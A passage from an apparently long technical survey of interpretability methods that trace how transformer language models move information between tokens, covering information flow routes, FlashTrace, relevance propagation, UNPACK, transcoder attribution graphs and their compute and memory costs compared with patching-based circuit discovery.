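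Function words such as prepositions formed clusters by part of speech, while nouns and other content words were mostly mixed together. The patterns depended more on the current token than on the next one. They also differed clearly between the first piece of a word and later pieces, and between the first digit of a number and the rest.

Two kinds of heads help explain this. Ferrando and Voita call a head a previous-token head if it takes more than half of its influence from the previous token in at least 70% of cases. Almost all such heads were by far the most important in their layers. Subword-merging heads take information from the earlier pieces of the same word and do almost nothing at a word's first piece. They were in the lower layers and were also among the most important heads there. Researchers already knew both kinds from translation models, but tracing the routes showed that they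 mattered in ordinary text, not only in tasks built to reveal them.

In one cluster on the map, 823 of the 826 tokens were the first full stop in a text. From the first few layers to the last few, attention and MLP blocks added almost nothing to the vector at this position. Later tokens attended to it much as they did to the start token, and in one head they divided their attention between the two. This happened even when the full stop did not end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas". The first full stop seems to act as an attention sink, so a sink need not be the first token.

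Ferrando and Voita then compared 1,000 sentences from each of several domains. Heads with low importance on web text became important for code, arithmetic or languages other than English, with different heads for each domain. Most of the heads important for addition were also important for subtraction, but a few were active for only one. They also checked which words the OV maps of the specialised heads promote. Some of the code heads promoted words such as "return" and "iPhone", and some of the non-English heads promoted pieces of words from many languages. This agrees with the importance scores, but without an intervention it does not show that the model needs these heads for code or translation.

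The study compared English, Russian, Italian and Spanish and found heads for non-English text in general, but none specific to a single language. The researchers suggested that Llama 2 had been trained on too little text in the other languages to develop such heads.

A later paper, *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), qualifies this finding. It used information flow routes, with a threshold of 0.03, on smaller multilingual models. In BLOOM-560M, similar heads were active on English and Chinese IOI sentences. Their activation frequencies had a correlation of 0.72, compared with only 0.48 between English IOI sentences and an English past-tense task. The paper also used patching and found nearly the same circuit in both languages.

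In the past-tense task, the model had to predict the second verb in sentences such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also walked." In Qwen2-0.5B, one copying head was often active in both English and Chinese, while another head, which promotes past-tense forms, was often active in English but not in Chinese. The second head is language-specific in this comparison, but Chinese verbs do not change for tense, so it may respond to past-tense endings in any language that has them. A comparison of average importance over general text could easily miss a head with such a narrow function.

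The routes are useful for this task because the Chinese verb is the same in both tenses, so patching has no pair of prompts to compare. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the routes tend to give larger circuits with more generic components than patching does. The generic heads in GPT-2 small are consistent with this finding.

### Tools for exploring the graph

An older tool, VISIT (Katz and Belinkov, 2023), also prunes the graph of a single forward pass, but its graph includes individual neurons. It keeps the highest-scoring edges at each step instead of applying a threshold. The score is the attention weight for a value vector, the activation for a neuron, and the length for a vector that the model adds to a sum. VISIT labels each node using the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix to find which word scores highest. The graph covers the computation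 at the last position and takes the keys and values of earlier tokens as given, so it does not trace how information reached those positions.

Katz and Belinkov pruned the graph this way because a few heads seem to dominate each attention block. On 100 factual prompts that GPT-2 medium answered correctly, only the few heads with the longest output vectors shared many of their top 50 words with the block's output.

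They also drew layer 10 of GPT-2 small on an IOI sentence. One head there read the value vector from "Mary" and wrote a vector that ranked "Mary" last. This matches a head that Wang and colleagues had found to work against the right answer. The output of the whole attention block favoured "John" and gave "Mary" a probability of about 2%. But after the model added this output to the residual stream, the probability of "Mary" was almost 93%. The label on a single block can therefore be misleading about which token the model will predict.

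Katz and Belinkov warn that leaving out weakly active neurons might mislead users, and they did not test their graphs by intervention.

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) provides an open-source interface for viewing these routes. A user enters a text, selects a token and sees the routes to its top node, and can adjust the threshold. Clicking on an attention edge shows which head was mostly responsible for it, and clicking on an MLP shows the neurons that contributed most. For each head, the tool displays a map of attention weights next to a map of contributions. On the contribution map, a head's values at a position sum to its importance there, so a head that attends strongly to a sink looks nearly blank. The tool also shows which words each block or head promotes or suppresses.

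The tool supports GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, and users can add other models. Tufanov and colleagues tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters on a single machine. They suggest, without reporting results, that it could be used to check whether a model calculates a sum or retrieves a memorised answer, or whether unwanted behaviour takes a different route from normal behaviour. The second use would be valuable for safety work, but confirming that the route causes the behaviour would require an intervention.

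### Extending the routes to long answers

The routes explain one predicted token, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. The answer then depends mainly on this reasoning, so the search assigns most of the importance there and little to the prompt. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles this with FlashTrace, which uses the same ALTI rule. FlashTrace explains a whole span of tokens, then traces the reasoning back in a further pass.

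To explain a span $S$, FlashTrace adds up the vectors of its tokens and scores each source by its closeness to the total. For one head, what source token $j$ sends to the whole span is

$$\sum_{i \in S} A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV} = \Bigl(\sum_{i \in S} A_{ij}\Bigr)\, x_j W_{OV},$$

so the OV map has to process each source only once, however long the span is. For a span of 5,000 tokens, this took less than 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes when Pan and colleagues computed the routes separately for each token.

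The first pass explains the answer. The second explains the reasoning tokens, weighting each by its score from the first. Suppose the first pass gives 0.1 to the prompt and 0.9 to the reasoning, and the second gives 0.3 of the reasoning's share to the prompt. The prompt's total is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37.

Adding up the span's vectors can hide a contribution. If two tokens in the span have the vectors (3, 1) and (−3, 1), their sum is (0, 2), and a source that supplied the 3 gets no credit. This effect seems small in practice. On multi-step questions, a version that handled every token separately scored only slightly better in a deletion test (0.116 against 0.128, where lower is better) and took 15 times as long.

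Pan and colleagues compared the two methods on answers from Qwen3-8B. Recovery is the proportion of relevant prompt tokens that a method ranks in its top 10%. The deletion score measures how probable the response remains as the top-ranked tokens are deleted, so lower is better.

| Task | Recovery, routes | Recovery, FlashTrace | Deletion, routes | Deletion, FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding two facts in a long text | 0.471 | 0.483 | 0.075 | 0.068 |
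| Tracking a variable, four steps | 0.253 | 0.755 | 0.102 | 0.110 |
| Tracking a variable, ten steps | 0.155 | 0.514 | 0.153 | 0.143 |
| Questions that combine facts | 0.268 | 0.384 | 0.074 | 0.033 |

FlashTrace found about three times as many relevant tokens when the model had to track a variable, but the deletion scores hardly changed. Recovery depends on which tokens the task's designers consider relevant, while deletion measures an effect on the model. The second pass clearly helps find the source of the reasoning, but its benefit for faithfulness is less certain, except on questions that combine facts.

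One extra pass may also miss evidence that reaches the answer through many weak routes. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that reasons about images. The important evidence, an officer's cap, reached the answer through several words in the model's reasoning, such as "wearing" and "badge". The relevant image patch ranked 164th out of 176 by direct attribution, 51st by the best path, and 2nd by the sum of all paths.

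VTRACE builds a graph with one node per token, averages contributions over the layers, and sums all paths with the same series as *SCAN*, but weights longer paths differently. Removing the indirect paths raised its average deletion score over six benchmarks from 0.327 to 0.362 for image patches alone, and from 0.187 to 0.273 for patches and words together, so the benefit extended beyond one picture.

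This seems to contradict Jin and colleagues, whose best-path score beat sums over all paths. But their prompts called for one-token answers, while VTRACE explains long responses that combine several pieces of evidence. The graphs also differ, since VTRACE uses measured contributions between tokens instead of attention weights between layers. Together, the results suggest that pruning to a few strong routes is safer for simple retrieval than for long reasoning.

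Yuan and colleagues also compared token scores based on the routes with those from attention rollout. When they deleted both patches and words, the routes did better on five of the six benchmarks and tied on the sixth. When they restored the top-ranked tokens to a blank input, rollout did better on two of the benchmarks. FlashTrace beat the routes on all six in both tests, and VTRACE beat FlashTrace.

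All of these methods discard negative contributions, so a token that makes the response less likely cannot get a negative score. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows negative scores by passing slopes backwards from the log-probability of the response. On a standard attention model, it found 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant tokens in a long text than FlashTrace did, and it had the best deletion scores on most tasks.

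## Attributing a predicted token or a concept direction to earlier tokens

Rollout, ALTI and information flow routes score contributions to the whole vector at a position, so their scores don't depend on which output we want to explain. To explain one output, we can choose a direction in the residual stream and measure how much each token contributed along it.

### Scoring against a direction

Let $u$ be the chosen direction. A source's score is the dot product of $u$ with the vector that the source transferred. The score can be negative, and the scores of all sources add up exactly to the dot product of $u$ with the whole vector. The table applies this score to the three vectors from the earlier comparison of scoring rules.

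| Vector | ALTI | $u = (1, 0)$ | $u = (0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 1)$ | 0.80 | 3 | 1 |
| $(1, 0)$ | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| $(-1, 1)$ | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum: $(3, 2)$ | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The third vector, which ALTI scored at zero, supplies half of the component along (0, 1) and counts against the component along (1, 0).

To explain a token's logit, we set $u$ to that token's vector in the unembedding matrix. To explain why the model preferred "Mary" to "John", we subtract the vector for "John" from the vector for "Mary". The difference is usually the safer target because it cancels any constant added to every logit, and such a constant doesn't affect the probabilities. GPT-2's raw logits are often around −100, and a method that divides such a logit among earlier tokens mostly explains the constant. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, found this problem with AttnLRP.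 Its ranking of tokens passed a deletion test on only 6% of sentences when they explained the raw logit, and on 99% when they first subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary.

### Pulling the direction back through the layers

The positions that a head reads already hold information from several tokens, so a single dot product doesn't reach the input. With frozen attention, we can continue by regrouping the terms:

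$$\bigl(A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}\bigr)\, u = x_j\, \bigl(A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, u\bigr).$$

The left side is what position $j$ contributed along $u$ at position $i$. The right side is the dot product of $x_j$ with a new direction, $A_{ij} W_{OV} u$. We can therefore trace $u$ at position $i$ back through the head to this new direction at position $j$, one layer earlier.

Suppose the attention weight is 0.5, $u$ is (0, 1), and the OV map is

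$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $W_{OV}u$ is (2, 0), and the new direction is (1, 0). If the earlier position holds (3, 1), it contributes 3, which comes entirely from the first entry even though we asked about the second.

Each position can influence the target through several heads and later positions, and also through its own residual connection. We therefore add up the directions that arrive by all these routes:

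$$u_j^{\ell-1} = u_j^{\ell} + \sum_{i \ge j} \sum_h A^h_{ij}\, W^h_{OV}\, u_i^{\ell}.$$

The recursion starts at the top of the network with $u$ at the position of the prediction and zero everywhere else. At the bottom, a token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the direction that has reached its position. The recursion stores only one direction per position, whereas DecompX stores a vector for every input token at every position.

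This avoids two of the errors that come from multiplying shares. In the proportional-mixing example, the pulled-back direction at the middle position is (0, 1), so token $a$, which supplied (1, 0), scores 0 and token $b$ scores 1. In the cancellation example, the contributions of (0, 2) and (0, −2) along (0, 1) sum to zero.

LayerNorm fits into the recursion if we hold its divisor constant. Dunefsky and Cohan (2023), in *Observable Propagation*, compared directions computed with and without LayerNorm and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. They also proved that for a random direction in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the average angle between the two directions is under about 4 degrees. The divisor still matters when we compare tokens, because each position has its own.

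MLPs are harder to trace through. Dunefsky and Cohan replace each MLP with its tangent at a chosen input and trace the direction back through this linear approximation. Relevance propagation uses the same straight line as DecompX, and ALTI-Logit doesn't trace back through the MLP. As the GELU example showed, neither the tangent nor the DecompX line gives the effect of removing a token.

### Concept directions

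The vector $u$ in the recursion doesn't have to come from the unembedding matrix. It can also be the direction of a probe (a linear classifier trained to detect a concept in the model's activations) or a steering vector (a vector added to the activations to change the model's behaviour). The scores then show which tokens moved the residual stream along that direction. Only an intervention can establish whether later layers use it.

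Dunefsky and Cohan traced the difference between the logits of "she" and "he" back through the model to find which directions it used to choose a pronoun after a name. Because these directions are ordinary vectors, Dunefsky and Cohan could compare them with the directions for predicting a person's occupation from a name. The model used the same features for both tasks, which suggests a mechanism for occupational gender bias.

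The direction can also belong to a feature found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits a feature's activation by source position, then by the features present at that position, and repeats this down to the input tokens. In one prompt, the method traced information about "Dave" through the token "is" to the final position. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) first attributes the important SAE features to the layer's activations, then attributes those activations to the input.

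### ALTI-Logit

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALTI-Logit, which combines a signed target with ALTI's shares. ALTI-Logit first splits the logit into one term for each block that wrote to the last position. It then splits each attention block's term by source position, using the dot product with the unembedding vector. Finally, it multiplies by the ALTI shares for the layers below to trace those positions back to the input tokens.

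Suppose an attention head at the last position reads two positions, which add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". If the token "upon" accounts for half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, its attribution is 10 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 6.

The target therefore affects only the last step of each route. At earlier steps, the shares are the same for every target, so the proportional-mixing error returns.

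Even so, using a target for the last step can substantially reduce alignment errors. On the 508 German–English sentence pairs used earlier to test the ALTI rule, scoring each source word by its effect on the logit of the translated word reduced the alignment error rate from 38.8% to 26.0%. In a larger multilingual model, the rate fell from 36.4% to 27.3%.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested ALTI-Logit on sentences in which grammar determines the next word. They used it to explain the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect forms, such as "has" and "have", and checked how highly it ranked the earlier word that determines the correct form. It did better than gradient methods and than deleting words one at a time. A simpler version, which assumes that each position still represents only its own token, did about as well when the determining word was close. ALTI-Logit did better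 when that word was far away, where we would expect mixing between positions to matter more.

### Relevance propagation

In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a value's share of the logit is its relevance. In a linear layer, where output $j$ is $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij}$, an output with relevance $R_j$ passes relevance to the inputs in proportion to what each supplied:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i\, w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j.$$

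If two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to an output of 4 whose relevance is 8, they receive relevances of 12 and −4, which still sum to 8.

This is the pull-back recursion in another form. If we write each relevance as the value times a direction, $R_j = z_j u_j$, the divisor cancels, leaving $R_i = z_i \sum_j w_{ij} u_j$. An implementation can therefore freeze the nonlinear parts, run an ordinary backward pass, and multiply the gradients by the activations. Arras and colleagues proved this equivalence for LRP and extended it to AttnLRP.

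Newer models such as Llama need one more rule because their MLPs multiply two branches together, and gradient times activation would attribute the full product to each branch. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) halves the gradient at each such product so that the two attributions sum to the product.

Arras and colleagues compared these methods with ALTI-Logit on 29,000 natural sentences where the model had to choose between a verb's singular and plural forms. They used each method to attribute the difference between the two forms' logits to earlier tokens, then checked where it ranked the verb's subject. The score is one divided by the subject's rank, averaged over the sentences the model got right, so a method that always ranked the subject second would score 0.5.

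| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP (frozen attention) | AttnLRP | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit was best in GPT-2, and AttnLRP was clearly best in Llama, so a result from one model family is weak evidence about another. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. In example sentences from the smaller Llama model, ALTI-Logit gave a high score to the token that marks the start of the text, which may be part of the reason.

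The scores also depend on the labels. Ferrando and colleagues had used similar data but marked the first subject in the sentence as correct, even when it belonged to a different verb. Marking the right subject raised ALTI-Logit's score in GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81.

The signs of the scores were less informative than their order. Arras and colleagues also counted how often a method gave a positive score to the subject and to no other token. LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit all did worse than random signs, which means they gave most of the other tokens positive scores too. Like other tests against human judgement, these tests do not measure faithfulness directly.

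### UNPACK: crediting keys, queries and values

Methods that freeze attention give no credit to the tokens that determine where a head attends. Chen and colleagues' UNPACK credits these tokens without changing the prompt or running a backward pass. It treats both attention and MLP blocks as weighted sums of values. In an attention head, the values come from source positions and the weights are the attention weights. In an MLP, the values are the neurons' fixed output vectors and the weights are their activations.

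The method first assigns each component a credit equal to the dot product of its output and the target direction. It then repeats two steps.

1. **Divide the credit among the values.** A source position or neuron gets a share according to how far its part of the output points in the relevant direction. For components that write directly to the final vector, this is the target direction. For earlier ones, it is the direction of the block's own output.
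2. **Pass the credit to earlier components.** In an MLP, the credit goes to the components that activated the neuron. In a head, a third goes to those that built the key at the source position, a third to those that built the query at the reading position, and a third to those that built the value.

In the earlier "river: M" example, the head at the last position added 4.5 to the logit of "M". UNPACK divides this equally among three branches, giving 1.5 to each. The value branch leads to the token "M", the query branch can reach "river" in the question, and the key branch can reach "river" in the record. The equal split is a convention, like AttnLRP's division into halves, and the published sensitivity tests did not vary it.

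UNPACK also stops using the target after the first step. If a single first-layer head collected tokens $a$ and $b$ in the proportional-mixing example, the value branch would credit both equally because both point along that head's output, whereas the pull-back recursion would give $a$ no credit.

Dividing credit into signed shares could also make the numbers grow without limit over many layers. If two components contribute 5 and −4, dividing by their sum of 1 would turn one unit of credit into 5 and −4. UNPACK therefore never divides by less than 80% of the total absolute contribution. Here it divides by 7.2, which gives 0.69 and −0.56, so most of the net credit disappears. On a small set of prompts, the method did no better than chance without this minimum and worked about equally well at every setting from 20% upwards.

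#### Recovering a known circuit

Chen and colleagues call starting the search at a component other than the logit "rerooting". They used it to check the connections that Wang and colleagues had found by patching on the IOI task. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated name and pass this information to the S-inhibition heads, which change the name mover heads' queries so that the name movers don't copy the repeated name to the output. The table shows how highly UNPACK ranked the expected heads among all attention heads above layer 0, over 100 prompts.

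| Starting point | Branch | Expected source | Median rank | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | query | S-inhibition heads | 1 | 100% |
| S-inhibition heads | value | Duplicate-token heads | 1 | 95% |
| S-inhibition heads | value | Induction heads | 2 | 96% |
| Induction heads | key | Previous-token heads | 3 | 98% |

On the name movers' key branch, the S-inhibition heads had a median rank of only 10 and appeared in 48% of cases. UNPACK thus identified both the right heads and the input through which they act, which a single score per head could not show.

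Chen and colleagues also measured how strongly each component affects later attention scores and MLP inputs in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. When they removed a component's output from the input to later blocks, the rise in perplexity correlated with this measure at 0.72 to 0.96 within a layer. This supports the edges of UNPACK's graph, but the measure does not use the credit rules, so the result provides little evidence about the token scores.

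#### High credit on every prompt

The ranking in the table leaves out layer 0 because its components would fill many of the top places. Chen and colleagues ran the same analysis on sentences with three different names, where the model has no repetition to detect. They counted how often each component still appeared among the sources for the connections in the table. The frequency fell by 30 to 70 percentage points for the circuit's heads in layers 2 to 6, and by at most 19 for other heads. It hardly changed for components in layer 0, whose credit seems to work like a bias term, present whether or not the model is doing the task.

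High credit on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a component matters for the task, but constant credit doesn't prove that it is irrelevant. Two of the layer-0 heads are duplicate-token heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and they write something at every position, whether or not a name is repeated there. To tell the two cases apart, Chen and colleagues needed a matched prompt, which this kind of method is supposed to avoid. They had no such prompt for the greater-than task, where the best-ranked members of the known groups were mostly near rank 10 before layer 0 was excluded and in the top four afterward.

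#### Token scores

Chen and colleagues took 300 ordinary sentences and removed tokens from GPT-2 small's input in order of score, once starting with the highest and once with the lowest. Each order gives a curve of the predicted token's probability as tokens are removed. They measured the average gap between the two curves, where a larger gap is better.

A second test checked for suppression in the IOI sentence. With "John" as the target, the second "John" should get little credit, because it triggers the heads that suppress the name. A new name in the same slot served as the comparison. UNPACK gave this name 23.9% of the positive credit for predicting itself and 8.7% for predicting a different name. The repeated "John" got 7.3%. The index in the last column is the drop from 23.9 to 7.3 divided by the drop from 23.9 to 8.7. It is 0 if the repeated name keeps all its credit for being copied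 and 1 if it loses all of it.

| Method | Depends on target | Attention | Gap in deletion test | Suppression index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | yes | traced | 0.085 | 1.09 |
| AttnLRP | yes | traced | 0.066 | 0.89 |
| LRP | yes | frozen | 0.049 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes | no | frozen | 0.084 | undefined |

In the deletion test, UNPACK did about as well as information flow routes, whose scores ignore the target, so knowing the target added no measurable benefit for confident predictions in ordinary text. The target is useful in the suppression test. Information flow routes gave the new name 7.2% for either prediction, so they cannot separate copying from position. Of the other three methods, LRP with frozen attention registered the least suppression, as we would expect if the suppression works through queries. The index has no correct value, as Chen and colleagues note, so it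 doesn't show that UNPACK is more accurate than AttnLRP.

### Attribution graphs over learned features

UNPACK's nodes are heads and MLPs, which take part in many unrelated tasks. Other methods trace features, which are easier to interpret. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a much wider network trained to give the same output while using only a few of its features at a time. Each feature has an encoder vector, whose dot product with the MLP's input determines how active the feature is, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output.

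This removes the difficulty with MLPs, because the search can stop at a feature and start again. To explain why a feature is active, we use its encoder vector as $u$. An earlier feature at the same position contributes its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with $u$. For example, a feature with an activation of 3 and a dot product of 0.5 contributes 1.5. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. A token at another position contributes through a head by the pull-back formula. The search keeps the largest contributions and repeats the procedure for each feature found. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) points out that the graph for a given input is then strictly linear, so one forward and one backward pass are enough.

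In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built attribution graphs for an 18-layer model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their transcoder features can write to all later MLP outputs, which shortens the chains of features. With attention and normalisation frozen, the weight of an edge between two features is the sum over all paths connecting them through OV maps and residual connections, which is the same sum that the recursion computes. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the graph for the completion "DAG" had three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group".

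Information flow routes use a local threshold to prune the graph, whereas Ameisen and colleagues prune by each node's direct and indirect influence on the output. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, which leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

The transcoders only approximate the MLPs. When the largest one replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same in only half of the test cases. The graph for each prompt therefore includes error nodes that make up the difference. These nodes have no inputs, so credit that reaches them cannot be traced back to a token. For a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the graph could not show why the model refused. The graph predicted the effects of changing a feature's activation reasonably well a few layers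 later but much worse many layers later.

Attribution may not require learned features. Arora and colleagues applied relevance propagation directly to the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. For subject–verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the behaviour, and removing them eliminated it. This circuit was as compact as those made of SAE features, required no extra training and left no error nodes.

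### Explaining where a head attends

Attribution graphs inherit the main weakness of frozen attention. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the heads attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this omission made the graph essentially useless.

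Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by breaking down the attention score, the number that goes into the softmax. If SAE features $f_m$ with activations $a_m$ describe the query position, and features $g_n$ with activations $b_n$ describe the key position, the score is

$$x_q W_{QK}\, x_k^\top = \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n \, f_m W_{QK}\, g_n^\top + \text{bias and error terms},$$

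where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term belongs to a pair of features. UNPACK divides the same score separately on each side, so it can identify the components that built the query and those that built the key, but not which of them matched. Kamath and colleagues also record how much each head contributed to every edge, so that users can look up the scores of the heads that matter.

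In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended to "Sally" partly because that token carried features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed these features from those heads' keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to change 3–10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensate when a few stop attending.

The method also explained an answer that the earlier graphs had not. The model was asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and it answered "B". The earlier graph traced this answer only to the letter "B" in the list. The attention scores showed that the heads attended to options based on a "correct answer" feature. Moving that feature to another option changed the model's choice.

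These case studies include interventions, so the evidence is better than for most token scores, but they cover only a handful of prompts. The breakdown explains an attention score but not the final attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all competing positions. It also produces many terms, since 100 active features on each side give 10,000 pairs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* tries to reduce this number by splitting the space that queries and keys share into a few low-dimensional parts. In language models, it found parts that match tokens by category and others that track which items belong together.

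## Cost and accuracy compared with patching-based circuit discovery

Speed is one of the main reasons to trace flow through a graph instead of patching. A flow graph uses numbers that the model has already computed, while exact patching reruns the model for every connection it tests. However, gradient approximations to patching need little more compute than flow graphs, and they are far more accurate on MIB, the interpretability benchmark that includes both kinds of method.

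### Counting passes through the model

A circuit graph has nodes for the embedding, the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the output, but not for individual tokens. Each component has an edge to every later component that reads its output from the residual stream. If we count a head's query, key and value inputs separately, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.6 million.

Exact edge patching applies activation patching to one edge at a time, so it requires a separate forward pass for each edge. At 20 milliseconds per pass, testing every edge on one pair of prompts would take 11 minutes for GPT-2 small and nearly nine hours for Llama 3.1 8B.

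Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automated Circuit DisCovery) in 2023 to automate this search. It works backwards from the output and removes edges whose replacement hardly changes the result. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that ACDC still needs a separate forward pass for every edge.

Attribution patching estimates the same effects with gradients. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

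$$(a_u - a_u') \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v},$$

where $a_u$ and $a_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and counterfactual prompts, $a_v$ is the input to $v$, and $m$ is the output measure, such as a logit difference. Suppose $u$ writes (2, 1) on the original prompt and (0.5, 1) on the counterfactual, and the gradient at $v$ is (0.4, −3). The estimated effect is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The second entry has a steep gradient but adds nothing, because it is the same on both prompts.

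All edges into $v$ share one gradient, and all edges out of $u$ share one difference. Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to score every edge, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the same count. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) turned this into edge attribution patching (EAP), which ranks edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top ones.

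EAP uses a linear approximation of how the output changes between the two prompts. Suppose the output equals an activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that, and the activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching lowers the output by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives a score of 0. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points along the path from 0 to 3. With five evenly spaced points, at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, only the first has a slope of 1, so the average slope is 0.2 and the estimated drop is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6.

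Using KL divergence as the output measure can also make every score zero. KL divergence measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones, so it is at its minimum before any patching, and its gradient there is zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* therefore used task-specific measures.

Mueller and colleagues tested two versions with integrated gradients, each with five steps. EAP-IG-inputs interpolates between the input embeddings of the two prompts, while EAP-IG-activations interpolates the activations of each layer separately. The table gives the approximate computation needed for one prompt or pair of prompts.

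| Method | Work | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | a forward pass per edge | 32,491 | 1.6 million |
| EAP-IG-activations | a forward and backward pass per step and layer | 60 | 160 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | a forward and backward pass per step | 5 | 5 |
| EAP | two forward passes and one backward pass | 3 | 3 |
| Information flow routes | one forward pass, then arithmetic | 1 | 1 |

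### The claim of a hundredfold speed-up

Ferrando and Voita describe information flow routes as about 100 times faster than patching. Their method took 5 seconds on 50 IOI prompts, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC. They took the ACDC time from the ACDC paper, so the two times may come from different hardware. ACDC also returns one circuit for the whole batch, while their method returns a separate graph for each prompt.

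Most of this advantage disappears when the routes are compared with attribution patching. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so EAP needs the equivalent of about four forward passes, while the routes need one. This count leaves out the arithmetic on the edges. The routes took 0.1 seconds per prompt, much longer than a modern GPU needs to run GPT-2 small on a short sentence, so most of the time probably went into scoring edges. Ferrando and Voita did not time attribution patching, and it could be just as fast.

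The amount of arithmetic also grows with the square of the prompt's length. In Llama 3.1 8B, scoring every attention edge for 8,192 tokens requires processing about 140 trillion vector entries, roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the forward pass. The backward search avoids much of this work by scoring only the edges into nodes it visits, but Pan and colleagues' timings showed that long answers can still be slow.

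The routes have a clearer advantage when we want to explain many predictions. One forward pass supplies the values needed for every position in a text, while attribution patching normally needs a backward pass for each prediction, or 1,000 backward passes for a text of 1,000 tokens. The routes are therefore well suited to surveys of ordinary text, such as the study of which heads matter in Llama 2.

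### Memory

Long prompts also make it impractical to store all the attention weights. For a model with 32 layers, 32 heads and 8,192 tokens, at 2 bytes per weight, the matrices take up

$$32 \times 32 \times 8{,}192^2 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 137 \text{ GB}.$$

This is more than an 80 GB GPU can hold, even without the model. Leaving out the half that the causal mask sets to zero reduces the memory needed to 69 GB, but quadrupling the number of tokens would increase it sixteenfold. Fast attention software avoids the problem by computing the weights in small blocks and never storing a full matrix, so a program that needs the matrices has to either store them or recompute the weights.

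Few methods need all the matrices at once. Rollout can average the heads as it goes, and the averaged matrices for all 32 layers take 4.3 GB. A best-path search works through one layer at a time, and each layer's matrices also take 4.3 GB. The search for information flow routes needs only the rows of the positions it visits, and one position's rows across all 32 heads take half a megabyte.

Attribution patching doesn't need to store the attention matrices, because the backward pass can recompute them in blocks. Some other circuit methods use much more memory. For the larger models Mueller and colleagues tested, uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which uses training to learn which edges to keep, did not fit on an 80 GB GPU even with one example at a time.

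### How the benchmark scores a circuit

MIB compares circuit discovery methods on IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from a test called ARC. For each method, Mueller and colleagues build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. They patch everything outside each circuit with values from the counterfactual prompt and compute the faithfulness $f$, defined earlier. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is then

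$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk,$$

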